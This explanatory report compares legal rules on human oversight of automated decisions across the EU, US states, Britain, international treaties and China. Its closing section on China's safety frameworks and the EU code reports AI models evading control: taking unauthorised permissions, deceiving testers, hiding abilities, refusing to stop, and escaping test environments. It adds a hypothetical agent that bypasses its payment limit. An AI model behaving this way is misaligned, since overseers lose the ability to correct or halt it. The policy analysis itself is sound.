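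The word "solely" in the GDPR leaves room for the same rubber-stamping as "only" (仅) in the Chinese law. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Article 26(2) of the AI Act uses almost the same words to describe the people who oversee an AI system.

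The Court of Justice of the EU blocked another way of avoiding Article 22 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay loans and sells them to lenders. After a lender turned down a person identified as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to explain the score. SCHUFA outlined its scoring method but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

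The judges held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. SCHUFA's argument would have left a gap in protection, because the agency knew how it calculated the score but would not have had to explain it under the rules on automated decisions, while the lender would have had to explain it but could not. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so, unlike the Chinese right, it applies even if nobody objects.

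The judgment did not settle how strongly a lender has to draw on a score for the score to count as a decision. If a lender treats the score as one of six factors and regularly lends to people with poor scores, the agency can argue that it made no decision. National courts have to decide this from evidence of how lenders behave, which lenders have little reason to volunteer.

The same reasoning could apply to hiring. In the process Punzi and colleagues describe, software reads the CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and recruiters make the final choice. If a recruiter reads 20 of 300 applications, a person has chosen among those 20, but no person seems to have decided on the other 280.

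Breaches of Article 22 of the GDPR carry fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act's maximum for failures of oversight.

### Has the data omnibus changed Article 22?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed two laws that people often confuse because both are called the Digital Omnibus. The one on AI became law in July 2026. The one on data, which would amend the GDPR, is still under negotiation.

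The Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may take solely automated decisions. A company could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions, which is a fair description of the new structure. The practical effect would depend largely on the contract exception. A lender that could use it for every loan would seldom need a human unless a customer asked for one.

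Member states also seem to have had doubts. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February, appeared to drop the new structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment stand until those negotiations produce a law.

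### When a human in the process makes no difference

Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

According to Arthur Cox's summary, the Commission reasons that a person's involvement can't change a system's intended purpose or the area where people will use it. Human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing it exempted a system from that requirement. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the high-risk class includes systems that don't make decisions themselves. In employment, it is enough that the person deciding relies significantly on the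 system's output, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

The draft does allow human involvement to count, in limited cases, towards exempting a system from the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a system in a listed area can be exempt if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or improves something a person has already finished. Software that tidies up the wording of a recruiter's own report might qualify, but a credit-scoring system would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people.

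| Arrangement | GDPR Article 22 | High-risk under the draft guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Software refuses loans to individuals by itself | Applies | Yes |
| An employee confirms every refusal without reading the file | Applies, since the check is a token gesture | Yes |
| An employee studies each file and often departs from the score | Does not apply to the lender's decision | Yes |
| A credit agency sells scores on which lenders draw strongly | Applies to the agency | Yes |
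| Software scores a sole trader using only business data, without evaluating her as a person | May apply, because she is an individual | No |

The last row may apply to the shopkeeper. Hogan Lovells reports that the draft excludes scores for sole traders if the provider doesn't intend the system to evaluate a natural person and the system uses only business data. The AI Act would then not require a lender to assign an overseer if it scored only her shop's sales, but it probably would if the lender also used her personal bank statements.

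Agents could also be classed as high-risk in ways their providers don't expect. The draft treats several agents working together towards a high-risk purpose as one system, so a provider can't avoid the rules by splitting a hiring tool into parts that look harmless. General-purpose products count as high-risk unless their documentation consistently excludes high-risk uses. Hogan Lovells calls this a "very significant expansion" of the rules. An office agent that pays invoices would be unaffected until its provider advertised that it could also sort job applications.

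The guidelines came out more than three months after the legal deadline of 2 February 2026, and the Commission accepted comments until 23 June. The guidelines cover only classification. The Commission has not yet issued separate guidelines on how it interprets the oversight duties.

### The draft European standard

Much of the missing detail is supposed to come from a harmonised standard. The European standards bodies had planned to cover human oversight in a document on logging and transparency, but later moved it to a separate part, prEN 18229-3. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English draft in August 2026 and sells it from about €105. The free table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows its general approach.

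The draft standard sorts oversight into three categories: retrospective review, in which people examine outputs afterwards; alert-triggered intervention, in which the system alerts a person when something looks wrong; and continuous monitoring, in which someone watches all the time. None of the headings mentions approving each decision in advance, although a separate clause covers letting a person disregard an output. If the final text keeps this structure, a provider could meet the standard with a system whose outputs people review only after it acts, at least where the risk allows it.

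Other headings deal with problems that the Act leaves open. One clause covers the time within which a person has to react, and another covers cases where a human cannot technically intervene in real time. A trading or braking system, for example, may act in milliseconds, too fast for a supervisor to press a stop button. The headings also cover "overload and conflict", which may give authorities something firmer to rely on than the word "support" when one officer has to check 300 refusals.

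The standard goes further than Article 14 on automation bias, with a clause on testing as well as one on awareness. Together these two clauses take up less than a page, while those on biometric identification take up more than two pages. The biometric clauses cover technical barriers against unreviewed matches and mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent of each other.

For the moment the standard is only a draft, and companies will be free to ignore the finished version.

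### Spain's guidance

Some national authorities have issued guidance without waiting for the standard. AESIA's December 2025 guide, which came from a Spanish pilot scheme for testing AI under supervision, is not binding either, but it is more concrete than the Act.

Its best idea is a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether the overseers notice. At the lender, the software might occasionally recommend refusing an applicant with an excellent record. If the officer confirms the refusal, the lender learns that the officer missed a clear error, which a training certificate would not show. A sensible lender would intercept the planted error before it reached the applicant. One drawback is that staff who know about the test may hunt for planted errors and trust the system more on days when they find none.

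AESIA also recommends a governance model that brings together managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, with training followed by an assessment. The information on the screen should suit whoever reads it. In the guide's other example, a system that grants social aid, officials see how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families get similar results. Families that are refused should learn why and what would have to change for them to be accepted.

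The agency accepts that people can't take part in every decision, and thinks that in many cases they shouldn't. It holds that the less a person can oversee a system, the more checking and governance the system needs. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it lets a provider replace a human overseer with paperwork, and the guide sets no limit on that.

### What applies now, and the case for the delay

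The European Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
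| GDPR Article 22 | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 4, on staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025, in a weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26, Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26, Annex I products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The original deadline for AI in products was August 2027, a year later than the date Arthur Cox's table gives for both annexes. The delay is therefore sixteen months for a credit-scoring system and twelve for AI in a medical device.

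The Omnibus left the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakened the most closely related duty already in force. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. The law also lets the Commission limit Article 14 for products covered by safety rules that protect people at least as well. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

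The legislators' main argument for the delay is that companies did not have what they needed to comply, because both the standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The draft oversight standard supports this, since it appeared after the original deadline had passed. A provider trying to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what "effectively overseen" meant, build an interface around the guess, and perhaps rebuild it a year later. Large companies can afford that more easily than small ones. Without working authorities, the duties might also have gone mostly unenforced.

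This is a good argument for postponing Article 14 but a weaker one for postponing Article 26(2), because a lender doesn't need a European standard to train a loan officer and let her overrule a score. The legislators could have kept the original date for the deployer's duty to choose competent overseers and postponed the rest. Deployers depend on the provider's instructions, so this would have been untidy, but it would have protected some people sooner.

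AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, argued that the two proposals threatened to lower the protection of consumers and personal data. It also objected that the Commission was using a fast procedure meant for technical amendments to make far-reaching changes. The legislators insist that the Omnibus does not reduce protection. That is hard to accept for anyone whom a high-risk system assesses before December 2027, although the GDPR still applies.

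The Commission had wanted the rules to start applying once standards were ready, and no later than the two new dates. Parliament and the Council fixed the dates instead, and only a new law can postpone them again. Companies can therefore plan, and the law won't be held up if the standards bodies are late again.

The EU rules are stricter and better defined than China's ethics review, which is vague about users' ability to intervene. But China's review has been in force since spring 2026, while the EU rules do not currently bind anyone.

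The strongest objection to the delay is that it adds sixteen months' worth of credit-scoring and hiring systems to those exempt from the rules. Under Article 111(2), high-risk systems that providers launch before the new dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers deployers as well as providers. A provider that sells its credit-scoring software to a single lender in November 2027 can go on selling the same model to others for years without meeting Article 14, and those lenders need not assign an overseer under Article 26. Software that its provider updates often may lose the exemption quickly, depending on what counts as a significant change. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

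## What human oversight do the United States, Britain and international agreements require?

Neither the United States nor Britain has a general rule like Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The US government has put oversight duties on its own agencies and left private firms largely to the states. California and Colorado will regulate automated decisions about individuals from 1 January 2027. British companies may now make most such decisions without a human if the person affected can ask for human intervention afterwards. International agreements add little for now, because the OECD's AI principles are not binding and the Council of Europe's AI convention had not entered into force by the end of 2025.

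### What American agencies must do

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets the current rules for federal agencies. Vought issued the memorandum, usually called M-25-21, as director of the White House budget office, and it replaced one from the Biden administration. Its main purpose is to get agencies to use more AI, but it also requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses.

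AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights, safety, or access to things such as credit and jobs. Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact in a long list of uses, including hiring, medical diagnosis, crime forecasts and federal loans. If the shopkeeper applied for a federal loan and software decided her case, the agency would have to treat the software as high-impact unless an official explained in writing why it was not.

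Three of the seven safeguards concern human oversight. Agencies must assess the people who operate the system and give them training specific to it. They must ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable. People affected by a decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".

The training duty is fairly definite, but the words "suitable" and "when appropriate" leave the agency to judge its own arrangements. Some flexibility is unavoidable. Vought gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm and so cannot wait for a person's approval. The agency must still decide who is responsible for the mechanism.

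Agencies had 365 days to comply, until April 2026, and must stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements. On paper, American agencies are ahead of European lenders and employers, whose duties start in December 2027. But the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant who never gets her human review can't rely on it in court. It also exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems and small pilot projects.

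An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard if it would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to the budget office within 30 days and generally publish a summary. A Department of Homeland Security directive that took effect in September 2026 gives the department's own chief AI officer broader power to waive any of its internal AI requirements, including its bans on certain uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that such a waiver needs no independent review and never expires. The department's waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the yearly renewal in M-25-21 should still apply to high-impact AI, but no such requirement protects the department's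 own bans.

### When human review removes the safeguards

The budget office does not seem to have revised M-25-21 in 2026. The most important development was a memo advising agencies on how to interpret it in hiring, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office, confirmed that M-25-21 prevails wherever the two texts conflict.

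Under Kupor's test, whether a use is high-impact depends on what actually justifies the decision. If an official reads an applicant's documents, compares them with the job's requirements and records a reason based on them, the AI's summary is generally not a principal basis for the decision, and the use is not high-impact. If officials merely approve what the software produced, the use is high-impact, regardless of the written procedure. It is also high-impact if an official rejects someone by restating the software's reasons without checking them.

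This describes rubber-stamping better than most laws do. Oddly, though, an agency that relies on careful human review no longer has to apply the seven safeguards, which include testing the software and training the people who use it, who are the most likely to miss its mistakes. Kupor reduces the problem by asking agencies to check the accuracy of résumé screening on samples, especially where it would remove an applicant. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, a hiring system remains high-risk even if a human reviews its output.

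If 400 people apply for a post and each file takes ten minutes to read, an official needs 67 hours to review them all, so the AI saves little work. Kupor wants agencies to adopt AI partly to shorten hiring to 80 days. An official under that pressure may well read the summaries instead of the files, which would make the use high-impact even though no one had decided that it should be.

Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that agencies often treat a tool as low-impact merely because it doesn't make the decision directly. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), he called the evaluation of individual applicants the memo's most striking example, since a recommendation about a candidate is likely to strongly influence who gets the job.

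### The NIST framework

Private companies can use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the federal standards institute. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight, and specify who does what when people and AI work together. It also recommends having ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour departs from its intended use.

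A company using an invoice agent would satisfy the framework's advice if it had named the person who may switch the agent off and that person knew how. No authority would fine a company for failing to name anyone. The framework does have some indirect legal weight. Texas, for example, gives companies a defence under its AI law if they substantially comply with NIST's companion guide on generative AI.

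NIST is revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which relate to human oversight.

### California's test of human involvement

California's rules on automated decision-making technology come from the state's privacy agency. They cover decisions to provide or deny loans, housing, education, jobs and healthcare, and they apply when software replaces, or "substantially" replaces, a human decision. Software substantially replaces one if the business uses its output without human involvement. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, quotes the three conditions for involvement. The reviewer must:

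- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on 300 refusals a day would fail the second condition, even if her training and authority satisfied the others. California's test is in the regulation itself, while the similar European test for the GDPR appears only in guidelines.

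If the reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules do not apply to the decision, which gives businesses a good reason to employ competent reviewers. But each business judges for itself whether its reviewers meet the conditions. If it wrongly concludes that they do, it sends no notice that it uses such technology, and the applicant may never learn that there was something to challenge.

If the rules do apply, the business must tell people in advance and let them either opt out and have the business decide in another way, or appeal to a human who may overturn the result, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*. The business chooses which option to offer. Some job applicants get neither, because the rules exempt software that an employer uses solely to assess ability to do the job, as long as it works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

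The agency narrowed the rules considerably before it adopted them. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, complained that the definition no longer covered software that "facilitates" human decisions, so the right to opt out appeared to apply only where software fully replaces human judgement. The three-part test partly addresses that complaint, because a token reviewer doesn't count as human involvement. But software that strongly influences an attentive reviewer is now outside the rules.

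### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024 that never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits by Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department. The new law applies from the same day as California's rules but has different rules on human reviewers.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
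| Who must comply | Businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue | Organisations of any size, including nonprofits |
| Which software | Software that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision | Software whose output materially influences a decision |
| Does a competent reviewer take it outside the rules? | Yes | Not if the output still affects the outcome |
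| What people learn | How the software works, before the business uses it | That the organisation uses it, and its role after a refusal |
| What people can ask for | An alternative process or a human appeal, with exceptions | Correction of wrong data, and human review under rules still in draft |

Colorado's approach is closer to the EU AI Act, which also covers systems that only assist a human decision, while California's resembles Article 22 of the GDPR. Colorado's law is more useful to a shopkeeper applying for a loan if the loan officer reads every file but relies on the system's score.

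The state's attorney general published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on them on 26 October. The drafts include "meaningful human review". *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, counts this among the obligations with the greatest impact and asks for twelve months to comply once the rules are final. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw is right that businesses can't plan around such a promise, and consumers can't rely on it either if their bank makes an ordinary mistake.

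Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of xAI's lawsuit. But that suit challenged the old Act, and the draft rules for the new Act kept the January date.

### Can Washington override the states?

President Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. The White House proposed a national standard in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would displace state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) noted in late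 November that none of these measures was a statute. An executive order can't repeal a state law, though the threat of lawsuits and lost funding may persuade a legislature to weaken one.

Congress could override the states, but the bills are narrower than the president's order. A June draft would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would affect state laws on the most advanced models more than those on loan and job decisions, because it preserves rules for deployers and users. Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, now wants to let states keep stronger rules. Her party takes control of the House in January, so California's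 and Colorado's rules will probably start on time.

### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

After leaving the EU, Britain kept the GDPR's ban on solely automated decisions, with the same exceptions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that ban with new rules that took effect in February 2026.

The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may now take such decisions on almost any lawful basis, including their own legitimate interests. They must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions now apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin.

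A lender in Leeds could therefore refuse the shopkeeper's loan using software alone and without her consent, as long as she could then have a person review the decision. A lender in Lyon would first need the decision to fall under one of the GDPR's exceptions. The British rule is now closer to Article 24 of China's data law, which also leaves it to the person to object, but the British rule expressly provides for human intervention.

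Parliament did not fully define "meaningful". Organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can specify by regulation which arrangements do or do not count as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to set a test as precise as California's, or to declare a very brief check sufficient.

In guidance on AI written before the Act, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said reviewers must take an active part and have the authority and competence to go against the software's recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation, look at all the input data and consider other relevant factors. A bank clerk who sees only a score of 62 can't do that, however much authority she has. The regulator put this guidance under review when the Act passed.

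British courts also might not follow the SCHUFA judgment. It came after Brexit, so they may take it into account but are not bound by it. If they don't follow it, SCHUFA's rejected argument could still succeed in Britain.

### The OECD principles and the Council of Europe convention

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the current text, those who develop and operate AI should adopt safeguards "such as capacity for human agency and oversight". There should also be mechanisms, as appropriate, so that people can have a system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed" if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways.

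This covers both everyday corrections and permanent shutdown, so it goes further than the right to suspend a system in the 2021 Chinese norms. But it is only a recommendation, and the words "such as" make human oversight one possible safeguard among several. China isn't an OECD member, but in June 2019 it joined the other G20 governments in endorsing principles drawn from the first version, which included the phrase "capacity for human determination".

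The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, has written a treaty on AI. Article 8 obliges governments to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks". It doesn't include the word "human", and a regulator or an auditor could provide the oversight. The treaty's explanatory report, which doesn't bind governments, suggests human review before or after any decision affecting human rights that AI makes or substantially informs.

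The United States, Britain, the EU and Israel were among the ten that signed the convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine followed in 2025. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and did not have them by the end of 2025. Even in force, it would leave governments much discretion over companies, because each government could either apply its obligations to private firms directly or take "other appropriate measures".

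### Duties to design and staff oversight, and rights to ask for it

Some of these rules require systems to be built so that people can intervene, others require a competent person to be there to intervene, and others allow the person affected to demand human intervention.

| Rule | Duty to design for oversight | Duty to staff it | Right to ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | A fail-safe, where practicable | Yes, for agencies | Review and appeal "when appropriate", not enforceable in court |
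| NIST framework | Advice only | Advice only | No |
| California rules | No | Only to hear appeals or to stay outside the rules | Opt-out or appeal, with exceptions |
| Colorado law | No | Only as far as human review requires | Human review, in draft rules |
| UK Act of 2025 | No | Only as far as the right requires | Yes, after the decision |
| OECD principles | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
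| Council of Europe convention | Left to governments | Left to governments | Procedural safeguards, once in force |

The EU has all three for private companies, in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, but only the GDPR article applies so far. Elsewhere, the right to ask for human review is the most common of the three. It is also the cheapest for companies, because most people who are refused never appeal. A lender that makes 1,000 automated decisions a week may need a reviewer for only a handful of them.

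The right to ask for a human also depends on the two missing duties. If the shopkeeper in Leeds uses it, the lender has to find an employee who understands the score and can overrule it, but no British rule requires the software's maker to show that employee how the system produced the score of 62.

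## How do China and Western governments prepare for advanced AI escaping control?

China's main preparation for loss of control is a voluntary safety framework, which the standards committee TC260 has rewritten every September since 2024. EU law requires companies that build the most powerful models to assess the risk, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them or take a model off the market. California makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York will do the same from January 2027. Neither state's law lets officials take a model off the market.

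Chinese officials use the same term, loss of control (失控), for both small faults and very large ones. If the invoice agent pays bills that nobody authorised, an employee can cancel its access to the bank account, and the damage is limited to the missing money. If the agent copied itself to a computer outside the company and kept running after the employee switched off the original, nobody at the company could stop it.

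### From a future danger to a present fault

The danger of AI escaping human control first appears in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), at the end of the list of risks. It is listed under "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the traditional social order. In a single sentence, the committee warned that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. The heading places this "in the future". Elsewhere in the document, "loss of control" has its everyday sense of a system, such as a self-driving car, failing because of misuse or an outside attack.

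In version 2.0, of 15 September 2025, TC260 added a new first step to the scenario, in which AI might go through "sudden, beyond-expectation 'leaps' in intelligence" (translated in Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*). A leap would be a problem for regulators because their methods rely on gradual progress. If each model is slightly more capable than the last, a laboratory can find a worrying ability while it is still weak, and officials can tighten the rules. After a leap, tests of the previous model would reveal little about the new one.

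The committee also added a fifth governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The Straits Times reported that an expert commentary on the regulator's website linked this principle to a scenario of "AI breaking loose".

The biggest change came in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026. In the preface, the committee writes that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend (自加速态势), in which models learn to improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. More importantly, the framework now lists some of the behaviour that version 1.0 assigned to the future as flaws of existing models, alongside made-up answers. To finish a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse a user's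 instructions.

An AI system doesn't need self-awareness to do any of this. An invoice agent told to clear every bill by Friday could find a way around its payment limit because the limit kept it from finishing. In a box on such behaviour, the drafters cite industry reports of models that refused to stop when users told them to, and conclude that these reports cast doubt on whether people can reliably interrupt AI systems.

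The fifth principle of Version 3.0, a technical document, repeats the four measures from Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech only two months earlier, including the cautious verb 推动构建 ("promote the building of").

### Circuit breakers and one-click control

Version 2.0 had an appendix on trustworthy AI that listed human control first. The appendix calls for a human control system at "critical stages" so that people make the final decision, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). It also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for "extreme situations".

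A circuit breaker works automatically. For example, it could halt the invoice agent if the agent tried to make more than fifty payments in a minute. Someone has to choose that limit beforehand, and an agent making forty-nine fraudulent payments a minute would not trigger the breaker. One-click control leaves the decision to a person, who can respond to problems no engineer foresaw, but only after noticing them. A sensible company would install both and keep the switch where the agent can't reach it.

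Either device works only on computers that the operator controls. This is a serious problem for China because its leading developers publish many models as open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run. If a developer found a dangerous fault in such a model, it could switch off its own service but not the copies run by others. TC260 concedes in version 3.0 that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that the developer can't repair all copies at once. Sheehan and Singer called the countermeasure in version 2.0 unsatisfying, since it amounted to a call for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others.

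Open models also have a defensive use, which Chinese developers emphasise. When the model-sharing platform Hugging Face investigated an intrusion in July 2026, it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI after more restricted American models proved less helpful, according to The Straits Times. This is a good reason to publish some models, but they remain just as hard to recall once published.

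### Who wrote the frameworks, and what followed them

The CAC guided the work on all three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework. The national computer emergency centre organised the drafting of version 2.0, according to the official announcement in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The acknowledgements list Alibaba, Huawei, research laboratories and universities. For version 3.0, TC260 brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology centre, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

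None of the versions is binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Chinese state television that regulators may use version 3.0 as a benchmark when supervising AI products, according to China Daily. Geopolitechs describes the yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence over AI without rushing into new binding rules.

Standards have followed each version quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and standards on labelling AI content have since taken effect. Emergency response guidelines came out on 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0. They help organisations classify and respond to AI security incidents, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they do not explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models.

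Within ten days of publishing version 2.0, the committee also invited experts to help write a standard for grading AI risks, which reached the draft stage in July 2026. The framework grades risks on five levels, from "low" to "extremely serious", based on the system's level of intelligence, its use and its scale, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Officials could eventually use these grades to decide which systems need a circuit breaker. For now, they can use labels and grades to identify AI and assess its risks, but not to stop it.

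Under version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, companies would assess themselves, third parties would verify the results, and regulators would carry out spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). In the same report, an official from the CAC's data centre said that regular professional tests of safety guardrails were still missing and urgently needed. A year earlier, Sheehan and Singer judged that China's system for evaluating frontier AI risks lagged behind the American one.

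### How serious do Chinese experts think the risk is?

Some of the experts who explained version 2.0 to the public described the risk as existential. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the core aim had shifted from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control, partly to protect humanity's long-term survival. The CAC published Wang's commentary on its own website, so the regulator was at least comfortable with the idea. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer that AI that repeatedly improves itself could lead to loss of control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the World AI Conference.

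Other experts are less worried. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. Many Chinese experts also believe that people can always contain a system by limiting its computing power, credit and permissions, or by shutting it down.

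There are good reasons for this view. An AI system needs computers, money and access to do harm, and people decide how much of each it gets. An AI agent that processes invoices but has no bank password can't empty the account, however clever it is. Such limits also cost little, and a company can set them today, before anyone solves the harder problem of giving AI the right goals.

But permissions and quotas are software too, and a capable system may get around them. In 2026, models got out of several test environments, which are made up of such limits and are usually set up by specialists who expect trouble. A small firm installing an agent will probably set its limits less carefully. The think tank's ranking is also open to objection, because a low chance of something happening soon justifies low priority only if the damage would be modest or there would be time to prepare later. The leap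 in version 2.0 would leave no such time.

Beijing has dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI development as an attempt to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The day before version 3.0 appeared, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. A stop button in China does not prevent risks from other countries' AI.

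Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to run into the risks that American companies were discussing. He said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" to feel those risks too, but acknowledged the need for balance. Some Chinese developers already see a problem. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, co-wrote a paper that describes the behaviour of agents as "untrustworthy".

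### The EU's rules for the most powerful models

The EU addresses this risk by regulating the companies that supply AI models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Its provider must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. These duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

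The general-purpose AI Code of Practice explains in detail how to meet these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting call its safety chapter "a voluntary tool" in a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's website. The duties are compulsory, so a company that doesn't sign the Code must show in some other way that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developers.

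Signatories must examine four systemic risks for every such model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists deception, self-replication, self-improvement and power-seeking as possible sources. TC260's list is very similar but also includes self-awareness, for which there is no known test.

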